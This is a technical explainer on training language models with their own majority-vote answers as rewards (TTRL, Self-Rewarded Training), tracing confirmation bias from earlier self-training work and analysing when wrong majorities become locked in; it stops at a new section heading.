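# How Training on Self-Consistency Can Entrench a Model's Systematic Errors

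## Training a model on its own most frequent answer

Developers commonly improve a large language model's reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each attempt with the known answer, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely in future. Known answers are expensive because people have to supply them, and for new or very hard problems there may be no known answer. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models without known answers, using the model's own most frequent answer to each problem instead.

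Training a model on its own most frequent answer often raises accuracy, sometimes by a lot. But on some questions the most frequent answer is wrong, and the training rewards the mistake. Researchers disagree about whether these mistakes become permanent or mostly cancel out, and much of the disagreement is about how the vote and the update work.

### Sampling and voting

A language model generates a response one token at a time, picking each token at random according to probabilities the model computes, so the same question can produce different responses. In mathematics, a response usually consists of reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed format, so a short program can extract the answer and compare it with others.

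Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made use of this variation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method samples multiple responses (40 in the main experiments) and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning that led to it. In their example, a word problem about selling eggs, two sampled solutions reach $18 by different routes. A third makes a mistake in one step and reaches a different answer, so the method returns $18. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with no further training. The method works only when final answers come from a fixed set, so that a program can tell when two of them agree.

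The *majority answer* to a question is the most common final answer among the sampled responses, whether or not it appears in more than half of them. A *wrong majority* is a majority answer that is incorrect.

### The training loop

Voting alone does not change the model, but Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the result of the vote to train it. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), takes a set of questions without answers and repeats the following steps.

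1. The model writes a group of responses to a question, 64 in the main experiments.
2. A program extracts the final answers and counts them. The majority answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, a label that the model itself produced and that training uses as if it were the true one.
3. Each response whose answer matches the pseudo-label receives a reward of 1, and every other response receives 0. This is the *majority-vote reward*.
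4. The program works out each response's *advantage*, a measure of how its reward compares with the rewards of the rest of the group.
5. An update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of responses with a negative one. The loop then starts again with the altered model.

For the last two steps Zuo and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training with ordinary rewards. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in a group, the advantage of response i is

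Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The same advantage applies to every token of the response, including the reasoning. GRPO also uses a clipping rule to limit what a single update can gain by moving a token's probability, and a penalty to discourage the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely about a response's value relative to the other responses in its group. The formula doesn't measure whether a response is true, so correctness can affect training only through the rewards.

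When the DeepSeekMath team trained a model with rewards based on correctness, its majority answers became more accurate, but it was no more likely to produce at least one correct response among many. The training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give good responses it could already write. The same kind of update can make bad responses more likely when the pseudo-label is wrong.

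Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL separately on each benchmark, using the benchmark's own questions without the answers, which is why the name includes "test-time". They took the vote over all 64 responses but used only 32 for the update, to save computation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

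A month later, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) described a nearly identical method, Self-Rewarded Training, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* It uses the same reward but updates the model with a related algorithm, RLOO. They define the advantage as a response's reward minus the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Each step sampled 32 responses to each of 16 questions and used all of them for both the vote and the update, except that responses with no readable final answer did not count in the vote. Most runs trained on large problem collections, one of which had 17,398 problems, and measured accuracy on other problems.

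Both methods take a new vote each time a question comes up in training, so the pseudo-label can change as the model changes. Earlier self-training methods, which also trained a model on labels it had generated, more often kept the labels fixed for a whole round. Voting again can correct a wrong label, but it can also replace a correct label with a wrong one.

The natural comparison for either method is *gold training*, which uses the same training loop but rewards the model for matching the *gold label*, the known correct answer.

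### A group of ten responses

Suppose a model writes ten responses to one question. Five give the wrong answer A, three give the correct answer, and two give other wrong answers. A is the most frequent answer, so each response ending in A gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each response ending in A has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each of the other five has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

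With the gold label, the three correct responses would earn the reward instead. The average reward would be 0.3, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46.

| Final answer | Responses | Majority-vote reward | Resulting advantage | Gold reward | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Correct | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +1.53 |
| Others (wrong) | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.65 |

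The majority-vote update pushes A up and pushes the three correct responses down as hard as the two stray errors. Gold training would have pushed the correct responses up and A down, and because correct responses were the minority, each would have received a larger push than A gets from the vote. Omitting the division by the standard deviation, as Self-Rewarded Training does, changes the sizes of the pushes (+0.5 and −0.5 under the vote, +0.7 and −0.3 under gold training) but not their signs. If the update has its intended effect, A will tend to take more than half of the next group.

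Researchers measure the quality of such training with two scores, both of which require gold labels. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions on which the majority answer is correct, so this question counts as incorrect. *Reward accuracy* is the share of responses that get the same reward from the majority answer as they would from the gold label. Here it is only two in ten, because only the two stray errors receive 0 either way. Reward accuracy can be far higher than label accuracy when the wrong answers differ from one another, and Zuo and colleagues base much of their explanation of why TTRL works on this fact.

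The formula also determines how strongly training reinforces the majority answer as agreement grows. If a share q of the group gives that answer, each of those responses has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), which is 2 when the share is 20%, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. Each majority response is therefore reinforced more strongly when fewer responses agree, although the answer is then less trustworthy. When all ten responses give A, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, and only updates on other questions could still change its answer.

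*Lock-in* occurs when nearly all responses to a question give the same answer and further training no longer changes it. It can preserve right and wrong answers equally well. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the AIME 2024 problems, it settled on a single answer to nearly every question. Accuracy levelled off without falling, which they attributed to the loss of the training signal. *Confirmation bias*, a term from the older literature on self-training, describes how a model reaches lock-in on a wrong answer by fitting its own wrong pseudo-labels and so becoming surer of them.

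### When voting helps and when it hurts

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose between two options independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth, whose bias shows more reliably as the number of tosses grows.

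Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Real jurors tend not to be independent, since they hear the same witnesses. Responses sampled separately from an unchanged model meet the independence condition well, because each is a fresh draw given the question. But the model may not be more likely to be right than wrong. If its most likely answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

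Take a question with two possible answers, on which each response has a 40% chance of being correct. One response is right with probability 0.40. With three votes, a correct majority needs two or three correct responses, and its probability is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 ≈ 0.35.

If each response is correct 40% of the time, a majority vote over 31 responses needs at least 16 correct ones, which has a probability of about 0.13. With 101 votes, the probability of a correct majority falls to about 0.02. If each response were correct 60% of the time, that probability would be 0.65 with three votes and 0.87 with 31.

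When more than two answers are possible, the correct answer can win the vote with a probability below one half. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that, as votes accumulate, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than a particular wrong one tends to 1 if the correct answer is more probable and to 0 if it is less probable. A correct answer with 30% of the probability therefore wins in the long run against seven wrong answers with 10% each but loses if a single wrong answer has 40%, so the result depends on how the errors are spread as well as on their total probability.

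In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) tested majority voting on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 256 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single response was right about 27% of the time, while the most frequent answer was right on 45% of the problems. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of the vote's successes, the correct answer was the most frequent but made up no more than half of the responses. At least one response was correct on 88% of the problems, so on 43% of them the model produced the correct answer but the vote selected a wrong one. The vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 responses per problem.

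This is a very small model, and stronger models have fewer questions where the majority answer is wrong although some attempts are right. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered every problem correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts, and its majority answer was correct on 87% of the problems. On the remaining 13% or so, a majority-vote reward would favor a wrong answer over a correct one the model can already produce.

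*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote can go wrong. The correct answer may be the model's most probable one but lose by chance in a small sample of responses. Or the population majority, meaning the answer that would win if the model gave unlimited responses, may itself be wrong.

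Sampling more responses makes the majority answer in the sample more likely to match the answer the model gives most often. When there are two possible answers and m votes, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the probability of a mismatch is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where p is the chance that a single response is correct. This bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. Consistent with this, when they compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 responses from a small mathematics model, larger groups gave steadier pseudo-labels and a steadier rise in accuracy.

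When the population majority is wrong, enlarging the vote makes the wrong label more likely. In the 40% example, a three-vote group still produces the correct pseudo-label about a third of the time, by luck, but a 31-vote group does so only about one time in eight. The vote count also doesn't show whether the majority is right, because 28 votes out of 31 for a wrong answer look the same as 28 for a right one.

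### Concentrated and shared errors

A *concentrated error* is a single wrong answer that takes a large share of the responses to a question. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If seven in ten responses give the ball's price as 10 cents (it is 5 cents), the error is concentrated. Wrong responses to a long multiplication tend to have slips in different digits, so almost no two are the same.

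A *shared error* is a mistake with a common cause on many questions, so rewarding it changes the model in a similar direction each time. Suppose a model sometimes drops a minus sign when it expands brackets. This makes some of its responses wrong on many algebra problems, but it need not produce the most frequent answer to any of them, because dropping the sign in different places can lead to different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pattern among human voters, in which common causes such as misleading evidence make people err together, and people who are usually reliable are more often wrong than right on some types of task.

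A *systematic misconception* is an error that leads a model to give mostly the same wrong answer each time it attempts a question, and that recurs across a class of questions. For example, a model might nearly always add successive percentage changes. It would answer that a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% has not changed, when it has fallen by 4%, and that two rises of 10% total 20%, when they total 21%. On each such question the same wrong answer wins the vote, and rewarding it strengthens the model's habit of adding percentages, which makes the same error more likely to win on the next question.

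When a model's wrong answers to a question concentrate on one answer, that answer is more likely to become the pseudo-label, and more responses then receive the wrong reward. If many questions share the same underlying error, the resulting updates reinforce each other instead of pushing the model in unrelated directions. Entrenchment is therefore most concerning for systematic misconceptions, and results from questions with scattered, unrelated mistakes are weak evidence about whether it occurs.

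A model can also learn to give the same answer to every question, because perfect agreement always earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen after prolonged training on a large problem set. A systematic misconception is a different failure, in which the answers still vary with the question but follow from reasoning that is wrong in the same way each time.

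## Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling and self-training

Researchers have trained models on their own answers since at least the 1990s, usually to make up for a shortage of human labels. In *self-training*, a model learns from labelled examples, labels some of the unlabelled ones, and then trains on both. This has sometimes removed many of a model's errors and sometimes entrenched them, so both sides of the current disagreement can cite older results.

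### Word senses, parsers and word lists

In 1995 the computational linguist David Yarowsky used self-training to work out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a passage. For "plant", his program started with two nearby words, "life" for the living kind and "manufacturing" for the factory. It labelled the passages containing these words, found other words typical of each meaning, used them to label more passages where the evidence was strong, and repeated the cycle. Its accuracy exceeded 96%. The method relied on two regularities of language: a word nearly always has the same meaning beside a given neighbour, and it nearly always keeps one meaning throughout a document. If the program mislabelled one "plant" in an article on botany, it could correct the error using the majority label for the word in that article.

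Parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences, gained much less. Eugene Charniak in 1997 and Mark Steedman and colleagues in 2003 trained parsers on their own output and got small improvements or none. In 2006, David McClosky, Charniak and Mark Johnson got a clear gain by using a second model, trained on human-checked sentences, to choose among the parser's candidate analyses. The parser then trained on the chosen analyses.

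Programs that build word lists show clearly how a mistake can spread. Such a program starts with a few seed words from a category, finds the contexts where they tend to appear, and uses those contexts to find new words to add to the list. *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Murphy and Curran, 2007) describes how one word whose main meaning lies outside the category, or one context that is too loose, can corrupt the whole category. James Curran and colleagues had named this failure *semantic drift* earlier that year. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives the example of a list of women's first names that turns into a list of flowers after Iris and Rose are added.

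The list of women's names might start with Mary, Patricia, Linda and Elizabeth. In the first round, the program finds that these words often follow "her sister", and that context adds Susan, Rose and Iris. All three are correct, but Rose and Iris are also flowers, and the errors start with them. In the second round, they lead the program to add the context "the scent of". That context adds Jasmine and Lavender in the third round, and by the fourth the list has enough flowers for "a bed of" to rank as a typical context, which adds orchids and tulips. The program ranks contexts by how many listed words appear in them, so each flower makes the next more likely.

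McIntosh and Curran measured the decline on ten biomedical categories, such as diseases and antibodies. They started each category with five hand-picked seed terms and added five terms a round for 200 rounds. Their algorithm, WMEB, had defences against drift, but its accuracy still fell from 90.3% on the first 200 terms to 82.3% on terms 401 to 600 and 62.0% on terms 801 to 1,000. Drift may not explain the whole decline, because the easiest members of a category also run out.

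They then ran WMEB 50 times from different sets of correct seeds and combined the lists by a weighted vote. Precision rose to 95.1% on the first 200 terms but reached only 65.0% on terms 801 to 1,000. With a second algorithm, BASILISK, voting raised precision considerably in the earlier ranges but left it at about 58% in the last. One would expect this pattern if the early errors differed from run to run and the late ones were shared, but McIntosh and Curran did not test that explanation.

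Mutual exclusion was a more direct defence. The program grows several lists at once and discards any word or context selected for two lists in the same round, so growing a flower list alongside the list of names would block "the scent of". Murphy and Curran also added extra categories to collect words known to enter the lists wrongly, and average accuracy on the first 50 terms rose from 69% to 75%. This defence requires someone to guess in advance which categories a list will drift into.

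### Why a wrong label is as easy to fit as a right one

In 2013, Dong-Hyun Lee applied the idea to neural networks that classify images and popularised the name "pseudo-label". The network gives each unlabelled image a probability for every class, and Lee used the most probable class as the pseudo-label.

Training lowers the loss, which for a single hard label is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and the network assigns 0.5 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.2 to fox. The pseudo-label is cat, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of cat to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The formula doesn't include the true class, so the network can lower the loss just as well by becoming more confident in a wrong label.

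The network computes a raw score for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. A training step uses the slope of the loss to raise the labelled class's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that class's probability, and to lower every other class's score in proportion to its own probability. Here the score for cat rises in proportion to 0.5, while the scores for dog and fox fall in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. Dog, the correct class, falls more than fox because the network had given it a higher probability.

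If each photograph had its own network, this procedure could never change any photograph's most probable class. Self-training can correct mistakes only because all the photographs share one set of weights, so fitting the labels on some changes the predictions on others. Whether that change helps depends on which labels are wrong and what the neighbours of the mislabelled photographs look like.

### Measuring confirmation bias

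Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied the problem on standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in ten and a hundred classes respectively. The researchers kept the labels for a few hundred or a few thousand images and hid the other labels. Their network trained on the labelled images alone for the first ten of 400 passes, then on all the images. They used soft pseudo-labels, which record the network's probability for every class instead of only its top choice, and updated them after each pass. Two extra loss terms discouraged the network from putting all images into one class and encouraged it to settle on one class for each image.

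They also tried two remedies. The first, *mixup*, trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. A blend of 70% cat image and 30% truck image is labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck, so predicting either class with certainty doesn't lower the loss. The second sets a minimum number of labelled images per batch, the group of images used for each update. With 500 labels among 50,000 images, a batch of 100 contains about one labelled image, and the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. Arazo and colleagues raised the number to at least 16 by repeating the labelled images.

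| Error rate on held-out images | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| With at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

Training on the labelled images alone gave error rates of 43.64% with 500 CIFAR-10 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different test images and a slightly different set-up, but naive pseudo-labelling seems to have helped a lot with 4,000 true labels and hurt with 500.

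Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was about the images it misclassified. Under naive pseudo-labelling, this certainty rose steeply during training, which is direct evidence of confirmation bias. Mixup kept it lower. With 500 labels, only the combination of mixup and a minimum number of labelled images converged to a good solution.

The remedies had limits. With 500 labels, raising the minimum number of labelled images per batch from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.68% to 19.40%. A different network design, trained with both remedies, had an error of 29.50%, which the researchers attributed to the network fitting wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the true ones properly. Further measures, including switching off random parts of the network during training and distorting the images' colours, reduced that error to 10.94%. In the final comparison, the original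 design reached an error of 8.80% with 500 labels. Confirmation bias in this setting was therefore severe but largely avoidable, at least for people who had some true labels and could check which remedy worked.

### Early errors and confident errors

A network makes most of its mistakes near the start of training. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) examined how much these early mistakes matter, using "two moons", an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They trained a small network with 2, 5, 10 or 20 labelled points per class. Pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 and 20, but clearly less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, further training did little to correct the remaining wrong pseudo-labels.

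Wen and colleagues then supplied extra, mostly better labels for five passes through the data, starting at the beginning of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Averaged over 20 runs, the extra labels helped more the earlier they were supplied. Two crescents of points are far from a realistic task, but the finding fits the sharp loss of accuracy that Arazo and colleagues saw with 500 labels.

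A common precaution is to set a *confidence threshold*, so that the network trains on a pseudo-label only if it gives that class a probability above, say, 0.95. This works if confident predictions are mostly right. Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, built a collection of handwritten digits in which 95% of the images were ambiguous, so that different digits looked alike. They tested FixMatch, a popular method that combines a threshold with training the network to give the same label to distorted copies of an image. Until the network had more than 200 true labels, over 40% of the pseudo-labels that cleared the threshold were wrong.

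With 250 true labels, training on those labels alone reached 82.3% accuracy on ordinary digits, while FixMatch reached 71.3% and simple pseudo-labelling with a 0.95 confidence threshold reached 75.9%. This is a harsh test, because some of the ambiguous images have no clearly correct label. In another collection, the digits were easy to tell apart but most images of each digit were near-copies. FixMatch reached 85.1% there, compared with 67.8% for training on the labels alone. A confidence threshold removes mistakes the network is unsure about, so it offers little protection against a concentrated error.

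In *Combating Confirmation Bias*, Ding, Yin and colleagues (2023) matched entries between a Chinese and an English database of facts, accepting as labels any pairs that their model placed close enough together. Over successive rounds, the numbers of correct and wrong matches both grew. A model's overall score can therefore rise while errors accumulate in its labels.

### When self-training provably removes errors

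*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained on pseudo-labels is more accurate than the pseudo-labels. The proof treats two images as neighbours if small changes, such as a slight shift or crop, can turn both into the same image. The model has to fit the pseudo-labels and is penalised whenever it labels an altered version of an image differently from the original.

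The main condition is *expansion*. A class expands by a factor c if, for every sufficiently small set V of examples in it,

P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ c · P(V),

where P is the share of the class that a set makes up, the neighbourhood includes V itself, and the left side cannot exceed 1. A second condition, *separation*, requires that very few examples have neighbours in another class.

Suppose three of 20 dog photographs have the pseudo-label "cat", and the class expands by a factor of five. The neighbourhood of those three then contains at least 15 photographs, at least 12 of them correctly labelled. If a model that gives neighbours the same label calls the three photographs cats, it must call their neighbours cats too, which contradicts at least 12 pseudo-labels. If it calls all 20 photographs dogs, it contradicts only three. Fitting the pseudo-labels as closely as possible therefore corrects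 the mistakes.

The theorem for pseudo-labels requires that fewer than a third of the examples in any class have wrong labels and that the expansion factor is above 3. Let c be the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/a, where a is the share of wrong labels in the worst class. The error of the trained model is then at most

(2/(c − 1)) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ,

where μ measures how far the true classes fall short of perfect separation. With c = 5 and μ close to zero, training at least halves the error. Wei and colleagues showed that some simple distributions meet the conditions, and they found neighbours of misclassified images among artificially generated pictures, which suggests that expansion is realistic for images. The guarantee applies to the model that best satisfies the training objective, and it doesn't say that training will find that model.

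A class whose pseudo-labels are all wrong breaks the first requirement. If all 20 dog photographs carry the label "cat", calling them cats contradicts no pseudo-label, so training neighbours to agree preserves the mistake. A smaller group can also stay wrong if it is isolated. Suppose the three mislabelled photographs show a rare breed and are neighbours only of one another. They make up less than a third of the class, but their neighbourhood is no larger than the group, so the expansion factor is 1 and no correct label can reach them. Under the theorem, training removes errors scattered among correct neighbours, but a systematic misconception is more like the wholly mislabelled class or the isolated group.

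Other theoretical results also rest on strong assumptions. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes an analysis of simple two-layer networks that assumes the observed labels contain no noise and the examples come from two round clusters.

### Unequal effects across classes

If self-training depends on correct neighbours, classes that start out accurate should gain most. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, tested this with a measure they called the *benefit ratio*:

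(accuracy after self-training − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all true labels − accuracy before).

A class has a benefit ratio of 0.7 if its accuracy starts at 60%, rises to 81% after self-training and would reach 90% with full labels. A negative ratio means that self-training lowered the class's accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 25 labelled images per class. Accuracy on automobiles started high and rose steadily, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When the researchers cut the labels to 185 and divided them unevenly among the classes, accuracy on dogs fell. With 150 unevenly divided labels, two of the ten classes lost accuracy under one method and four under another. Groups that started with higher accuracy also tended to gain more in datasets of news articles, questions and online comments.

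Their explanation is close to the dog example above. In a weak class, the network comes to give many of the altered copies of an image the same wrong label. Their analysis gives a rough formula, under which a group loses when the harm from its wrong pseudo-labels exceeds the benefit of having more examples to learn from. The formula assumes that the network assigns pseudo-labels only once.

Some classes were exceptions to this pattern and improved despite starting with under 30% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggested that modern methods reduce the inequality because they assign new pseudo-labels on every pass. More and better-balanced true labels also helped. In a dataset of online comments, three of eight demographic groups had negative benefit ratios with 400 labels, but all eight had positive ratios with 800 labels and balanced data. Average accuracy can therefore rise while some classes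 get worse, but a class with low initial accuracy won't necessarily be one of them.

### A language model trained once on its majority answers

When Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for language models in 2022, they suggested using the winning answers as training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues did so later that year in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had PaLM-540B write 32 solutions to each training question, kept only the solutions that ended in the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. They used no known answers to the training questions, although the prompts included a few worked examples written by people.

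On GSM8K, the accuracy of a single response rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost matching the 74.4% that the original model reached with voting. Accuracy with voting rose to 82.1%. After training on questions from six benchmarks together, the model also improved on six others that were not used in this training. Most of the gain depended on the written reasoning, since the accuracy of a single response rose only to 61.6% when the model trained on final answers alone.

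Some of the majority answers were wrong, but Huang and colleagues argued that these did little damage. On GSM8K, wrong majority answers usually had fewer votes than correct ones. A correct answer with 28 of the 32 votes adds 28 solutions to the training data, while a wrong answer with 8 votes adds 8, so doubtful answers get less weight without a set threshold. This protection fails for concentrated errors, because a wrong answer with 28 votes also adds 28 solutions. The reported scores are averages, so they don't show whether the model became more likely to repeat its wrong majority answers while improving elsewhere.

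One sign of greater certainty was that voting worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.7 before training and 1.2 afterwards. Temperature controls how varied the responses are. Huang and colleagues believed that training had made the model's output less varied, so it needed a higher temperature to produce a useful range of solutions.

### What changes under repeated reinforcement learning

TTRL and Self-Rewarded Training share the basic weakness of pseudo-labelling, which is that the model can score better on its training objective by repeating a mistake more reliably. The older pseudo-labelling results also suggest that more harm is likely where errors are concentrated or affect a whole class. Several other features of pseudo-labelling do not carry over as directly.

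In image classification, neighbouring images share a label, but two similar mathematics problems usually have different answers, so the correct answer to one cannot directly outvote a wrong answer to the other. Training on one problem can help with another only through a shared method. For example, learning to expand brackets properly on one problem may change the answer to the next. Wei and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, and majority-vote training includes no penalty for treating similar questions inconsistently.

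The new methods also have no labelled examples, so they can't put true labels into every batch, which gave Arazo and colleagues much of their improvement. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model partly substitutes for labels, but it ties the model to its earlier behaviour, including its mistakes. On the other hand, a large language model starts with far more knowledge than an image network that has seen 500 labels, so the early period may be less dangerous.

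Huang and colleagues took all their labels from the original model, so errors introduced during fine-tuning could not affect later labels. Such errors can affect later labels if the vote is repeated during training, and the image experiments suggest that updating labels in this way may help or hurt. Arazo and colleagues refreshed their pseudo-labels after every pass and still saw the model become more certain of its wrong predictions, while Zhu and colleagues credited fresh labels with improving performance on some weak classes.

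Fine-tuning gives every kept solution the same weight, but GRPO also gives each matching response more weight when fewer responses match. If 28 of 32 responses match, each has an advantage of 0.38, for a total of 10.6. If only 8 match, each has an advantage of 1.73, for a total of 13.9. The answer with less agreement therefore gets more total weight, which reverses the protection that Huang and colleagues described.

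Finally, Huang and colleagues discarded the minority responses, whereas reinforcement learning makes them less likely. If a share q of the responses gives the majority answer, each of the others has an advantage of −√(q/(1 − q)), which is −1 when the share is 50% and −3 when it is 90%. This helps to remove scattered mistakes when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, it penalises each correct response more heavily as the majority grows and correct responses become rarer.

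## The case that training makes a wrong majority permanent

The argument for permanence applies to each question separately. When a wrong answer wins the majority vote, the training update makes that answer more likely to win the next vote. No information about the correct answer enters this cycle, so a question that starts with a wrong majority should end with the model locked into the wrong answer.

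Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, gave an early formal version of this argument. They stated that majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even when that answer is wrong, and proposed rewarding features of the reasoning instead. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) then worked out how quickly the majority answer's probability should grow. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) Yuxin Zuo, who led the project, was also the first author of TTRL, so this criticism comes partly from one of the method's inventors.

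Taking larger votes or training on more questions does not solve the problem. In their 2026 analysis of pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues derived a limit on the error of a model trained on majority votes when there are two possible answers. One term in that limit is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong, and neither change reduces it.

### How the odds grow

He and colleagues start from a standard reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Their reference is the model at the start of each round, so the penalty limits how far the model can move in one round but not over many.

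Let p be the probability of the majority answer before a round and s its probability afterwards. Responses with the majority answer earn 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is s. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The cheapest way to reach a given s is to scale all the majority responses up by one factor and all the others down by another. The best s is then the one that maximises

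s − β[s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))].

The slope of this expression is zero when

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β,

which is the same as

s/(1 − s) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

A full round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether the answer is right or wrong.

Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer has 40% of the probability, the correct answer has 30%, and many other answers share the remaining 30%. The wrong answer's odds start at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and each full round multiplies them by e, about 2.72.

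| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the wrong answer | 0.67 | 1.81 | 4.93 | 13.4 |
| Share of the wrong answer | 40% | 64.4% | 83.1% | 93.1% |
| Share of the correct answer | 30% | 17.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

The correct answer's share shrinks at the same rate as the shares of the other minority answers. It starts at three quarters of the wrong majority answer's share and, after three rounds, is about one twenty-seventh of it.

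An actual training step covers only part of a full round before the model votes again, so He and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit, with the new share lying between the old share and s. Many training runs also use a β far below 1, and theirs had no penalty by default. With β at 0.1, a full round would multiply the odds by about 22,000, so the pace in such runs depends much more on the size and number of updates than on the penalty.

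### Whether the share must reach 100%

In their main theorem, He et al. assume that the majority answer stays the same and that its share rises in every round. They conclude that the share approaches 100% and that its distance from 100% is multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is about 0.37 when β is 1.

These assumptions are too weak to prove either conclusion. Suppose the winning answer's share goes from 40% to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, with each rise half as large as the one before. The same answer wins every vote and its share always rises, but it never passes 60%.

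In the appendix, He and colleagues replace the second assumption with a stronger one, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full-round value. This excludes steps that dwindle away, and the share then does approach 100%. The speed depends on the fraction. If every update covers a fraction h of the distance, then close to certainty the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of

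1 − h(1 − e^(−1/β))

per round. This equals e^(−1/β) only if h is 1, meaning that every update completes a full round. If β is 1 and each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor is about 0.94. Cutting the gap tenfold then takes about 35 rounds instead of two or three.

Even with full rounds, the stated rate holds only near the end. In the worked example, the gap falls from 60% to 35.6%, then 16.9%, then 6.9%, so the three rounds multiply it by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. The appendix wrongly treats the final factor as an upper limit for every round. The convergence result still holds, because the share never drops below its starting value, which keeps the factor below 1 by a fixed margin.

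The assumption that the majority answer never changes matters more. He and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the majority answer in a large enough group of responses is nearly always the model's most probable one, and that training then makes it more probable. To check this, they trained a model on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 responses per vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the responses, remained the most common throughout, and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

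With so many responses, chance has almost no influence on the vote. The ordinary runs by He and colleagues used groups of eight. In the worked example, the correct answer would win a vote among eight responses about 37% of the time, if the other answers are too scattered to win. After a win, a full round of training would raise the correct answer to 54% and cut the wrong one to 26%. With small updates, a single lucky vote has much less effect, but several in a row could still change which answer leads.

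### A penalty tied to the original model

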